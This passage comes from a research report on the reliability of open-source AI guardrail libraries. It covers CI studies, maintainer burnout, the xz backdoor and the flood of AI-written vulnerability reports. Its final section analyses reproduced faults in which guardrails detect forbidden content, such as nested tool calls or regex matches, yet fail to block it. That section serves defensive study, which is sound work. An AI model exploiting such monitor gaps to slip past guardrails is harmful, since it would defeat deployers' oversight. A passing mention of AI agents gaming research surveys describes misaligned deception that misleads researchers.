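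The researchers drew a graph from 39 earlier publications and tested it on 74 projects with CI and 74 without. Five of its ten predictions failed, including the one about age and commit frequency. They then revised the graph until the remaining predictions agreed with the data. In the final graph, age affects almost everything else: whether a project has CI, how much its developers test, how often they commit, how much they discuss changes, and how many bugs people report. Anyone who ignores age when comparing projects could therefore mistake its effects for those of CI.

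Soares and colleagues conclude that CI affects the number of bug reports and probably lowers it, but their tests do not establish either claim. A causal graph predicts independence only between variables that have no direct arrow between them. This graph had an arrow from CI to bug reports from the start, so none of the reported tests could have removed it. Independence tests also do not give the size or direction of an effect. Soares and colleagues cite the literature behind the arrow for the claim that teams with CI discover more bugs, which would raise the number of reports, and for the claim that their projects have fewer defects, which would lower it.

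In the raw data, the two groups did not differ significantly in bug reports (p = 0.13), although the CI projects were more popular and received more issues overall. Popular projects should get more bug reports, so this result is weak evidence that CI reduces bugs. The study's lasting contribution is its warning about age. From the comparisons so far, a deployer can reasonably expect a project with CI to handle more changes and find more of its own bugs, but cannot assume that fewer flaws reach users.

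### CI theatre

A project can run a CI service but neglect the habits that make it useful. Practitioners call this "CI theatre". *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in 1,270 Java and Ruby projects, using build records from 2012 to 2016. By their count, 60% of the projects committed code too rarely, and 85% had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days.

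Both percentages depend heavily on cut-offs that Felidré and colleagues took from their own sample, as they admit. A project counted as committing too rarely if it averaged fewer than 2.36 commits a day, the sample average. A few busy projects can raise an average so much that most others fall below it, and a small, stable library may not need daily commits. The four-day limit was the time within which three quarters of broken builds were fixed, so a project with dozens of broken builds would very probably have one that took longer.

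Their comparison by size does not depend on these cut-offs. Projects with fewer than 1,000 lines of code left builds broken for about 20 days on average, and large projects for one or two days. Felidré and colleagues suggest that small projects often rely on a single contributor and have few users pushing for a fix. The same could easily be true of a small guardrail package.

They also collected test coverage, the percentage of a project's lines of code that its tests run. Only 51 projects had usable data. Their coverage averaged 79% and ranged from 4% to 100%. ConnectBot, an app for logging in to remote computers from an Android phone, had the lowest. Its users could have learned very little from a green build, meaning one in which every test passes, because the tests ran almost none of the code.

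ConnectBot's coverage later jumped from 4% to 29% in one commit. That commit left some directories out of the build, so much of the increase may have come from measuring less code. A coverage figure is therefore of little use to deployers unless they know which code it includes. For a guardrail, 80% coverage could leave out all the code that handles streamed answers, or only the code that prints help messages.

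### Why bugs get past the tests of LLM libraries

The code that loads and runs language models is the closest software to guardrail libraries that has been studied in detail. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 313 bug fixes from 2024 and 7,748 tests in two such libraries: Hugging Face Transformers, which gives programmers a common way to use many different models, and vLLM, which runs models efficiently. Both are written largely in Python and have to keep up with new models, though neither is a guardrail.

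Tests had caught only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs when developers introduced them. This 6% is not the share of all mistakes that the tests catch, because when a test fails during work on a change, the developer usually fixes the problem before merging, and no separate bug fix appears in the history. The sample therefore consists mostly of bugs that had already got past the tests, so it is much better evidence of why bugs escape than of how many do.

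To find the reasons, Jiang and colleagues ran the test suite on 139 of the Transformers bugs. For 32% of them, no test called the faulty function, so the suite lacked what testers call a driver. For another 42%, a test called the function but not in the situation that triggered the bug. For example, the tests for one function ran it only with its use_cache setting off, but the bugs appeared when the setting was on.

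In the remaining 26%, the tests ran the faulty code and still passed because they lacked an adequate oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the result is right. In one case, a function that resized a model's table of word representations dropped a scaling step. The tests checked the new table's dimensions, which were correct. Full coverage would not have exposed any of these bugs. The share of bugs without an adequate oracle may be higher than 26%, because a function that no test calls could lack one too.

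Some tests also compare results against an unreliable standard. vLLM's tests often check its output against that of Transformers, so a mistake in Transformers could become the expected answer in vLLM. A guardrail project would run a similar risk if it used an older guard model's verdicts as the correct labels for testing a newer one.

A guardrail library could have any of these three gaps. A driver is missing if no test sends an answer through the streaming route. A case is missing if the tests put an email address in an ordinary message but never in the arguments of a tool call. An oracle is missing if a test checks that the detector found the address but not that the library masked it. A test of that last kind would miss the fault that Liao described in NeMo Guardrails, where a pattern matched but nothing blocked the output. Canary contracts can supply the missing oracle because they check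 both the detection and the action that follows.

Crashes were the most common symptom of the bugs in both Transformers and vLLM, but 37% of the Transformers bugs and 43% of the vLLM bugs produced wrong results without a crash. In a guardrail, these failures are harder to notice than crashes.

### What a green build can mean for a guardrail

A successful build shows that the code passed the checks written for it, under the conditions in which they ran. Those checks can be exact for the code that enforces a detector's result. If a detector returns "unsafe", the library should block the message every time, so even one failure in 1,000 runs is a bug.

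When a detector is a trained model, its tests need a different standard, because even a good model misses some harmful messages. If the tests require a perfect score, the build will always fail. If maintainers test only a few easy examples that the model always gets right, the build will still pass after the model gets much worse. They need a larger set of examples and a pass mark that allows for chance variation in the score.

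Suppose a detector recognises 90% of harmful messages and the maintainers want to know whether a new version is worse. If they draw 200 harmful examples at random and set the pass mark at 90%, an unchanged detector will fail nearly half the time. The table shows the results for lower pass marks, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Harmful examples | Pass mark | Detector still at 90% fails | Detector down to 85% passes | Detector down to 80% passes |
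|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 3% | 39% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

With 200 examples, the test reliably catches a fall to 80% but misses a fall to 85% about two times in five. With 1,000 examples, it catches both. The maintainers would also need a separate set of harmless messages with its own pass mark, because otherwise a detector could pass by flagging everything.

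The calculation assumes a fresh random sample each time, but maintainers will probably reuse the same examples. A small classifier that always gives the same text the same score will then get the same result on every run, so any drop is a real change on those examples. The examples are still only a sample of what users and attackers send, and an old set leaves out new kinds of attack. A language model prompted to act as a judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so its score can vary from run to run.

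Running a large model on 1,000 examples after every commit can be slow and expensive, so maintainers may replace it with a stand-in that returns a fixed verdict. The stand-in is sensible for frequent tests of the enforcement path, but it cannot reveal that the real model has changed its output format, as happened with Nemotron 3.5 and NeMo Guardrails. A reasonable compromise is to use the stand-in for every commit and the real model before every release. Maintainers also have to protect the CI system, because attackers can use its workflows to tamper with a release.

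### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL, the encryption library, is the best-documented case of a security project that improved its engineering. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private keys and passwords from servers over the internet. Walden (2020) used the project's version history, its public records and an interview with one of its developers to follow the project in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*.

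Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. Nearly 1,500 issues were open and unanswered. The developers had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan. They had once used Coverity, a tool that scans source code for likely mistakes, but their commit messages don't mention it between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after Heartbleed. The scanner had been of little use because the project had hardly anyone to act on its results.

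The project first gained funding and developers. The Linux Foundation set up a fund for critical open-source projects, which paid for two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. From July 2014, a core team member had to review and approve every change. In early 2015, the developers reformatted the code to a single style and began removing old parts. They adopted CI in August 2015, sixteen months after Heartbleed. The later version 1.1.1 had 152 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, compared with 42 in the version that was current at the time of Heartbleed. Test coverage rose from 55% in 2016 to 64% in 2019, which still left about a third of the code untested.

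The number of reported vulnerabilities rose sharply and then fell.

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| All years before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| The last four years before Heartbleed | 7.0 | 5.45 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

OpenSSL's vulnerability count made it look more dangerous while its developers were repairing it than when it was most neglected. The count rose because people were finding old vulnerabilities. Only five of the 91 reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is a poor indicator of a project's security.

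The same figure is weaker evidence that the new code was safer. Given the seven-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for OpenSSL, most flaws in the new code would not have been found by the end of 2016. The figures for 2017 to 2019 are more encouraging, because reports returned to roughly their earlier rate and were less severe, even though the project had several times as many commits a month and far more people and tools were searching for flaws.

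No one can say how much of this came from any one change. Funding, staff, mandatory review, code cleanup, tests and outside attention all increased within about two years, and each made the others easier. The rise in reports began more than a year before the project adopted CI, so CI cannot have started it. Fuzzing clearly helped, since all 16 vulnerability records that give a method of discovery list fuzzing. But the other records give no method, and people who use a fuzzer may be more likely to mention it. Heartbleed also brought scrutiny that few projects ever receive. Walden had no comparison project without the reforms, so the history cannot show what would have happened with the money but without CI, or with CI but without the money.

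A checklist would not have given much warning either. OpenSSL already met 62% of the criteria for a badge in good open-source practice before the reforms, and it earned the badge in February 2016. An overall score, such as the one OpenSSF Scorecard calculates automatically, can also hide the fact that a project lacks people to do the work.

A guardrail library can adopt some of these reforms with little work. One person can set up CI in an afternoon and add a test for each route through the enforcement path over the following weeks. Mandatory review is harder, because it needs a second person who understands the code and has time to read every change. OpenSSL's 2017 rules required two approvals for each change, which a project with a single maintainer cannot provide.

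## Surveys and first-hand accounts: maintainer workload and burnout

Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 61% of unpaid open-source maintainers work alone. A repository shows what these maintainers do but not how much time and energy they have left, so researchers have to ask them or read what they write about their work.

The survey answers leave little doubt that many maintainers have too much to do. There is much less evidence that overwork makes their code less secure, and most of it concerns volunteers, whereas the teams behind the main guardrail libraries are employed by companies.

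### What burnout is and how it could reach the code

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome caused by chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which asks about exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment, and the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which asks only about exhaustion and disengagement. Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), in *BurnRiSc*, argue that open source is close to a worst case for burnout because users can create any amount of work without any burden to themselves, and volunteers have no manager who could reassign some of it.

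An exhausted maintainer might leave a security report unread for weeks or approve a change after only a glance. When a maintainer keeps putting off releases, users go without fixes that are already finished. A maintainer who badly wants help might also give a near stranger the right to publish releases.

Small changes in these habits can add up. A hypothetical project that adds five flaws a year, each lasting four years on average, eventually has about 20 latent flaws. If careless review raises the number of new flaws by a quarter and slow triage makes each last a quarter longer, the total rises to about 31. A maintainer who is short of time but not burnt out could produce the same result.

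### What maintainers report

The best-known survey of maintainers comes from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and sells businesses information about their projects. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that the 2024 survey sampled 437 people, 45% of whom had more than ten years' experience. Tidelift found that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023, and most of these hobbyists would have liked to be paid. Only 12% of respondents earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects.

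Lippert reports that 22% of the maintainers surveyed had quit and another 38% had considered it. These figures may be less alarming than they sound. According to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, the question in the previous survey, which had similar results, was whether people had quit or considered quitting any one of their projects, so somebody who runs six packages and drops the least used one would count. The three most common reasons were competing priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%).

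Maintainers said they spent 11% of their project time on security in 2024, up from 4% in 2021. Grams acknowledges in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security* that part of the increase may come from a change in the answer categories. At 11%, a maintainer who works on a project for ten hours a week spends only a little over an hour on security.

### Who answers a survey

If the 437 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 60% figure would be under five percentage points. The larger uncertainty is about who chose to answer. If maintainers who had quit or thought about it were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share among all maintainers would be 43%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 75%.

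Self-selection could make burnout look either more or less common than it is. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, but Sanko and colleagues point out that disengagement is half of what the Oldenburg questionnaire measures, so the people furthest into burnout are the least likely to fill it in. Those who have already left may never see the survey. Many respondents also seem to have come from Tidelift's own network, since 19% received income from the company.

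Estimates of how many open-source projects have a policy on AI-assisted contributions can depend heavily on the sample. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. About a third said their project had a formal policy allowing such contributions and a tenth said it banned them, so more than four in ten reported a policy. Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for such policies directly in 1,000 popular repositories and found 118. Some projects may have adopted a policy between the two studies, and others may have one outside the repository, but people who answer a survey about AI probably also come from projects that have given it more thought.

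AI agents that game research surveys are a newer problem. Hilary Carter, who leads research at the Linux Foundation, discussed them in an interview with TFiR.

### Whether pay improves security practice

Tidelift reports that paid maintainers are on average 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. The difference varies widely by practice.

| Answer in the 2024 survey | Paid | Unpaid |
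|---|---|---|
| Use two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% |
| Scan source code for likely mistakes | 75% | 59% |
| Have a plan for disclosing security flaws | 66% | 43% |
| Sign releases and publish where they came from | 50% | 28% |
| Have several people review code | 53% | 27% |
| Work alone | 26% | 61% |

The last two rows are closely related, because a person who works alone cannot easily have several reviewers. If no solo maintainer has them, then 72% of paid maintainers with colleagues use such reviews (53 of the 74 in every hundred), as do 69% of unpaid maintainers with colleagues (27 of the 39 in every hundred). Having colleagues would then explain nearly all of the gap in review between paid and unpaid maintainers. Money may attract the colleagues, but Grams recognises that larger projects could instead find it easier to raise money.

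Pay could affect the other practices more directly, since one person can sign releases or write a disclosure plan. But Tidelift pays maintainers partly to adopt such practices, and its partners could make up as much as half of the paid group. The survey is therefore better evidence that maintainers will do specific security work when paid for it than that a salary makes them more careful.

### From stress to vulnerabilities

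Sanko and colleagues tried to detect burnout without a questionnaire. They calculated 14 signals from each person's public GitHub activity, including work at unusual hours, fewer commits and flatter language, and compared them with that person's past. Their 68 subjects included ten people who had publicly said they were burnt out. A sustained rise in the resulting score came 6 to 15 months before six of the ten announcements. Including brief peaks raised the count to eight. Eleven of the 46 comparison contributors also crossed the threshold at some point, though some of them may have been burnt out without saying so.

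Ten cases are very few for fitting 14 weights. When the researchers left out each case in turn and refitted the model, seven of the ten still stood out. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers used a second group of people whose activity had collapsed to fit the model, and a fall in commits is one of its most heavily weighted signals. More importantly for security, the outcome is an announcement or a drop in activity, and the researchers did not measure what happened to the code.

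Other studies also don't measure whether exhausted maintainers write or approve more vulnerable code. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) reports interviews with ten maintainers of nine projects and describes maintainers' labour as a resource that can run out, leaving a project unmaintained. Ellis and Bollampalli come closer in *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, which combines interviews with a statistical test of whether maintenance and security are associated, but poor maintenance has many causes besides stress.

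Ellis and Bollampalli begin with Log4j, a widely used logging tool maintained by a small group of volunteers. An ordinary update in 2013 introduced a critical flaw, and nobody reported it to the team until November 2021. A US government review partly blamed the limited resources of volunteer projects. Limited resources could plausibly explain why nobody looked for the flaw, even if no maintainer was burnt out. Some of the slow disclosures that Sridharkumar and colleagues describe involved inactive projects, which also links a lack of maintenance to delay but doesn't show why the maintainers had stopped.

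### How an attacker took over xz Utils

The 2024 backdoor in xz Utils is the clearest case of pressure on a tired maintainer leading to a security failure. xz Utils is a set of file-compression tools that comes with almost every Linux distribution. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone and without pay.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to the xz project. In the spring of 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Many investigators think these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He added that Jia Tan might take on a larger role.

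By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes, and in March published a release. In July, Jia Tan asked Google's free fuzzing service to turn off a feature when testing xz, which probably made the later backdoor harder to find. In February 2024, Jia Tan added files that looked like compressed test data but contained hidden machine code. The next release included a build script that extracted this code and inserted it into the compression library. The script was in the release package but not in the public repository, so a person reading the repository could not have seen the whole attack.

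On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads that library. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on such a machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024. It had been in a published release for five weeks and had reached test versions of several distributions, but few stable ones.

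The case proves that an attacker can exploit a maintainer's exhaustion to gain control of widely used software, but not how often this happens. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many overworked maintainers have handed control to strangers and how many of those strangers were attackers, and nobody has either number. Handing over a project often saves it, and successful handovers attract no attention. On the other hand, Freund's discovery depended heavily on luck, so there may be similar backdoors that nobody has found. Weeks after his announcement, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported turning down people it barely knew who had asked to become maintainers of one of its projects. That suggests attempts are more common than successes, but a few suspicious emails are not enough to estimate a rate.

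The attacker spent more than two years doing useful work and might have won over a well-rested maintainer too, so the case does not show that burnout was necessary for the attack to succeed either.

Tidelift asked maintainers how the xz attack had changed their attitudes. Two thirds trusted changes from people outside the team less, but only 37% trusted their fellow maintainers less. The attacker, Jia Tan, was a maintainer by the time of the attack. One respondent wanted to vet people more carefully but feared scaring away contributors the project needed. A solo maintainer who turns away every stranger avoids this kind of attack but has to keep doing all the work alone.

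### AI-written reports: from slop to overload

Generative AI has since made that work heavier. GitHub (2026) explained in February that a person can now produce a proposed change in seconds, but reviewing one takes as much work as before. Maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey estimated that about a quarter of the changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures are maintainers' impressions, and the question grouped low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, which can be good. Burnout was the main worry about AI-assisted work among maintainers of the large projects, while those on smaller projects worried most about code quality.

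The best record of how maintainers' workload has changed comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and library with billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about the work as it happens. During 2025 the project received a flood of "AI slop", reports that described functions and crashes that did not exist. curl had paid rewards for security flaws since 2019, but in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January.

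The reports then improved sharply. By October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described slop as practically gone since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and they were typically accurate. Asked what the project had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had just stopped paying for reports, though, which must have discouraged some people from sending junk. But in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also dates a general shift from junk to real findings to the spring of 2026, when AI companies released much stronger models for security work. So better tools are probably the main explanation.

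Better reports did not reduce maintainers' workload. A maintainer can dismiss an invented crash fairly quickly, but has to assess and fix a real one, and perhaps issue a public warning. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024. He said he was working more than ever before and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" that month, because different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

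Monthly reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from around nine to roughly 70, according to Poireault. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) cites Robinson's estimate that a report takes two to eight hours to handle. If that applied to every message, OpenSSL's monthly load would have grown from 18–72 hours to 140–560 hours. The upper figure is more than three people's full-time work. Some enquiries need only a short answer, so the true load is probably lower, but few projects could handle even half of it.

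curl changed its rules in October, after a spell of about ten new reports a day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, announced that it would handle flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only the more serious ones private. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. Public handling lets outsiders help with the fixes, but it also shows attackers the flaw before a fix is ready. That is a reasonable trade for curl's minor flaws. A guardrail project would have to be more careful, because a way past a filter can be easy to use as soon as someone describes it.

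A batch of 45 reports in November shows what a maintainer now faces. The reports came from OSS-Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open-source code for vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) sorted them as follows.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

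Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the maintainers had to assess nine reports for each vulnerability. The project had also raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so fewer reports qualified. In the one completely wrong report, the AI recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about, and a maintainer too tired to check could have accepted the change.

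### Whether AI tools relieve maintainers

Maintainers can also use AI to reduce their work. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, argues that AI is speeding up their work. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes maintainers using it to sort incoming issues, spot duplicates and apply labels. Three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet incoming submissions. People who use it estimate that it cuts the time they spend writing code by about half and the time they spend on review by more than 40%, although about one in five developers say it slows them down on the most complex tasks.

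A 40% saving disappears once submissions grow by about two thirds. If it applied to curl's security reports, four to five times as many reports would still mean 2.4 to 3 times as much work as in 2024. The saving on security reports may well be smaller, because people find it hard to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, and Stenberg finds AI tools weak at this too.

The tools help much more when the people who run them also fix the bugs. The security company Aisle has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl with its AI system, and its employees have written several dozen commits for the project. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for the cooperation. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Some of the patches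 proposed with the OSS-Scanner batch were almost exactly right, but more often the curl team had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open nearly two weeks after the reports arrived.

Automatic patching is likely to improve as models do. The decision to accept a change is harder to delegate, because somebody has to be answerable for what goes into a release. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) observes that assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Automatic patches alone would therefore save the smaller part of the time.

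He also expects the load to ease eventually, because the tools are mostly finding bugs that were already there. That will take longer if AI-written code is adding new flaws.

### Money and staff

Industry has responded with several large programmes. Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million to help maintainers cope, according to heise's *AI Slop vs. Open Source*. At an assumed $150,000 per developer per year, that would pay for about 83 developers for one year. In May 2026, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, a $5 billion effort to fix vulnerable open-source packages for Red Hat's business customers. Poireault lists four more coalitions announced by the end of July, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July, the US government also started Gold Eagle, which is to become a central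 clearing house for vulnerabilities.

Some of these programmes address a mismatch between the capacity to find flaws and the capacity to fix them. A security executive at Chainguard, the company behind another of the coalitions, told Poireault that banks were using AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. A shared team that writes and tests patches would help a maintainer more than another list of findings. OpenSSF has also published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, announced in November (OpenSSF, 2026), but someone must still have time to follow it.

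Money has rarely reached individual maintainers. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, only 3% of maintainers had received income from an open-source foundation and 1% from a government or other public body. Funding also varies widely between organisations. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, took in $2.4 million.

The sums and membership numbers measure effort, and the programmes are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce vulnerabilities. OpenSSL after Heartbleed is still the best example of new funding followed by better security, although other things changed there at the same time. A useful early measure would be how long funded projects take to release a fix after a flaw is reported, compared with similar unfunded projects. Ellis and Bollampalli recommend that sponsors invest in maintenance first and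 pay rewards for flaws last. curl's experience supports that order, because rewards attract reports even when nobody has time to read them.

### Volunteers and employees

Most of this evidence describes volunteers, whose position differs from that of employees on a guardrail team. Sanko and colleagues find that open source lacks a manager, whereas NVIDIA and BerriAI have managers who can assign a second engineer when one is overloaded, but can also move the whole team to another product. In Tidelift's survey, 24% of maintainers did their open-source work as part of a salaried job, so employees are a minority in the figures on quitting. The published results do not report guardrail projects separately.

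Harvey's purchase of Guardrails AI suggests that a guardrail can lose its maintainers for reasons that have little to do with burnout. Harvey's announcement presented the founders' move to Harvey's own projects as an opportunity and gave no hint that anyone was tired. A deployer watching for slow replies or irritable comments would have had no warning. A score like the one in *BurnRiSc* would not help much either, because it needs three years of a person's history and the main guardrail libraries are only about that old.

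Guardrail projects still depend on volunteers through the software they are built on. Stenberg's list of projects suffering from the flood of reports includes the Python language and urllib3, a package that many Python programs use to make web requests. Even a company that staffs its own guardrail library well may have to wait for an overloaded volunteer to release a fix for one of the library's dependencies.

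## Reproduced failures in guardrail code: when a correct detection blocks nothing

Even a well-staffed team can write a guardrail that recognises forbidden content and then lets it through. Finding out how this happens requires running the code and following a message from end to end, which Liao did for 18 faults that the maintainers of AI safety software had already fixed publicly. In each case the application kept working normally, but the evidence of a problem either never reached the safety check or never led to the right action.

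The 18 cases show that an enforcement path can fail even when the detector works. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Liao chose faults that could be reproduced reliably.

### The missing line in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails includes a check for text that matches patterns the deployer has forbidden, such as the format of a credit card number. Programmers write these patterns as regular expressions, or regexes, a compact notation for sequences of characters. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* describes the check as detecting and blocking matches in users' messages, the model's answers and retrieved documents, so NVIDIA clearly intended a match to lead to a block.

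In the version Liao tested, the detector returned a result with "is_match" set to true, but the regex check had no output mapping, the code that turns such a result into a decision to block. After the maintainers added one, the library blocked the same text.

The library's default rule probably explains why the missing code let the answer through instead of causing an error. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, a check without its own mapping used a default one, in which true meant "allowed", a number below 0.5 meant "block", and any result that was neither a true-or-false value nor a number was allowed. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, the regex check returns a bundle of three items: whether any pattern matched, the text, and a list of the patterns that matched. The default would therefore allow the answer even if a pattern had matched.

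If the detector had returned a plain "true" for "match found", the default would still have treated it as "allowed", but it would also have blocked every answer without a match, and users would have noticed almost immediately. The actual fault blocked nothing, so nobody using the application normally had any reason to suspect it.

Version 0.24.0 of the library removed both the mappings and the default. Built-in checks must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*. This would have prevented the regex fault, but similar faults are still possible. The flow, a script that determines what happens after each check, still has to read the decision, and a custom flow that doesn't will ignore a block. Older custom checks that used the mapping parameter now cause an error, but the documented error does not cover those that returned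 a plain true or false and relied on the default.

The new design also has a documented gap in how it handles streamed output, which reaches the user piece by piece. When a check rewrites a streamed answer, for example to mask an email address, the library does not apply the rewrite. The user can therefore see the address even when the detector correctly finds it and the check explicitly decides to mask it.

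NVIDIA reports several other repairs to how NeMo Guardrails acts on a check's result. An early one fixed an output check whose stop instruction did not always run. Version 0.21.0 repaired a connection to LangChain agents that mishandled text after a check had cleaned it. Before version 0.24.0, the library treated a check as successful when it could not parse the content-safety model's reply, and one of its services could report a pass when the requested checks could not run at all. These repairs suggest that the regex fault was not an isolated case, though a project that publishes detailed release notes will seem to have more faults than one that doesn't.

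### How Liao confirmed a failure

To decide whether a case counted, Liao ran each project's code from just before and just after the repair on the same input and compared the results. A bug report or code change was not enough evidence, because a patch might have repaired a real gap, added a feature or tidied the code without changing its behavior.

The input contained a canary, a harmless marker such as an invented password, the name of a banned tool or a word that matches a forbidden pattern. Liao put it only on the route that the repair had changed. If the marker had also appeared somewhere the guardrail already checked, the old version might have caught it there and hidden the fault. An ordinary jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safety training) can mislead a tester in the same way, because the harmful text may sit in several fields.

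Each test then recorded whether the marker reached the monitor (visibility) and, where the case involved an action, whether the block, redaction or interruption followed (the decision). A case counted only if the old version failed and the repaired version succeeded on the same measure. Liao uses the term "canary contract" for the combination of the two versions, the protection that should apply, the place for the marker and the two checks.

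Liao also needed evidence that the guardrail was supposed to cover the route, since otherwise any missing feature could count as a failure. The main evidence was a test or test data in eight cases, discussion among developers in five, configuration or documentation in four, and the treatment of an equivalent route in one.

The rules excluded versions that crashed or that blocked the content when something went wrong. They also excluded unmerged fixes and results that depended on randomness in a model's output. All 18 failures are silent because Liao looked only for silent ones, so the study cannot show what share of guardrail faults are silent.

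### The 18 cases

Twelve of the cases are in Python, four in TypeScript, and one each in Java and C#. Four cases come from LiteLLM and three from Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models. NeMo Guardrails and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, have two each, and seven other projects have one each. The study therefore covers more than guardrail libraries, but all the software in it must pass evidence between components before a safety check can work.

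In 14 cases, the fault reached an enforcement boundary, a point where the software should have acted. Five of these let through content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, a tool or request continued past a point where it should have stopped. In the other six, a configured hook, limit or policy update did not take effect. Of the four cases that did not reach an enforcement boundary, three left an evaluator or safety prompt without evidence, and one left evidence out of a monitoring record.

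The evidence for those 14 varies in strength. Seven show a difference in the framework's own action, such as a block only after the repair. Six show that a configured enforcement mechanism failed to work, but not that harmful content got through. The last depends on a stand-in for the program that would have used the result.

Liao also separates the cases by what the guardrail already covered. Nine are faults in established boundaries, where the old version was supposed to protect the affected route. Eight are gaps on new surfaces, where a framework had begun to support a new kind of input or output that an existing policy did not yet cover. Liao placed the remaining case in neither group, although its two versions clearly differ. The nine faults in established boundaries matter most to deployers, who had good reason to think they were protected. All nine reached an enforcement boundary,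 and they came from eight projects.

### Four places where the evidence gets lost

Liao sorts the failures into four families according to the first link that broke between the evidence and the decision.

| Family | What went wrong | Cases | In established boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence was not attached to the object that the monitor read | 5 | 2 |
| Adapter | A positive result did not lead to the intended action | 5 | 4 |
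| Authority | The policy code read the wrong one of two records | 4 | 3 |
| Surface | Content arrived by a new route that the monitor did not inspect | 4 | 0 |

Invariant, a tool that checks an agent's actions against a policy, discarded a violation it had correctly detected. Its analyser matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, but the label marking the event as pending was attached only to the message. Invariant filtered out violations without that label. A test for this failure has to nest the forbidden call inside a message, then check that the call has the label and that the policy triggers.

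The NeMo regex fault is an adapter fault. A test for this kind of fault has to trigger a detection and then check that the guardrail blocks the content. If it checks only whether the detector found the pattern, it will pass on the broken version.

Authority failures can occur when a framework records one event in two places. Suppose an agent calls a banned tool, and the framework records the call in a structured field while the accompanying text is harmless. A policy that checks only the text misses the call. The test for this failure gives the two records conflicting content and checks that the decision follows the one the policy is supposed to use. In a variant that Liao describes, the framework replaces an agent's public identity with that of an internal copy, so the policy code reads an identity that looks valid but is wrong.

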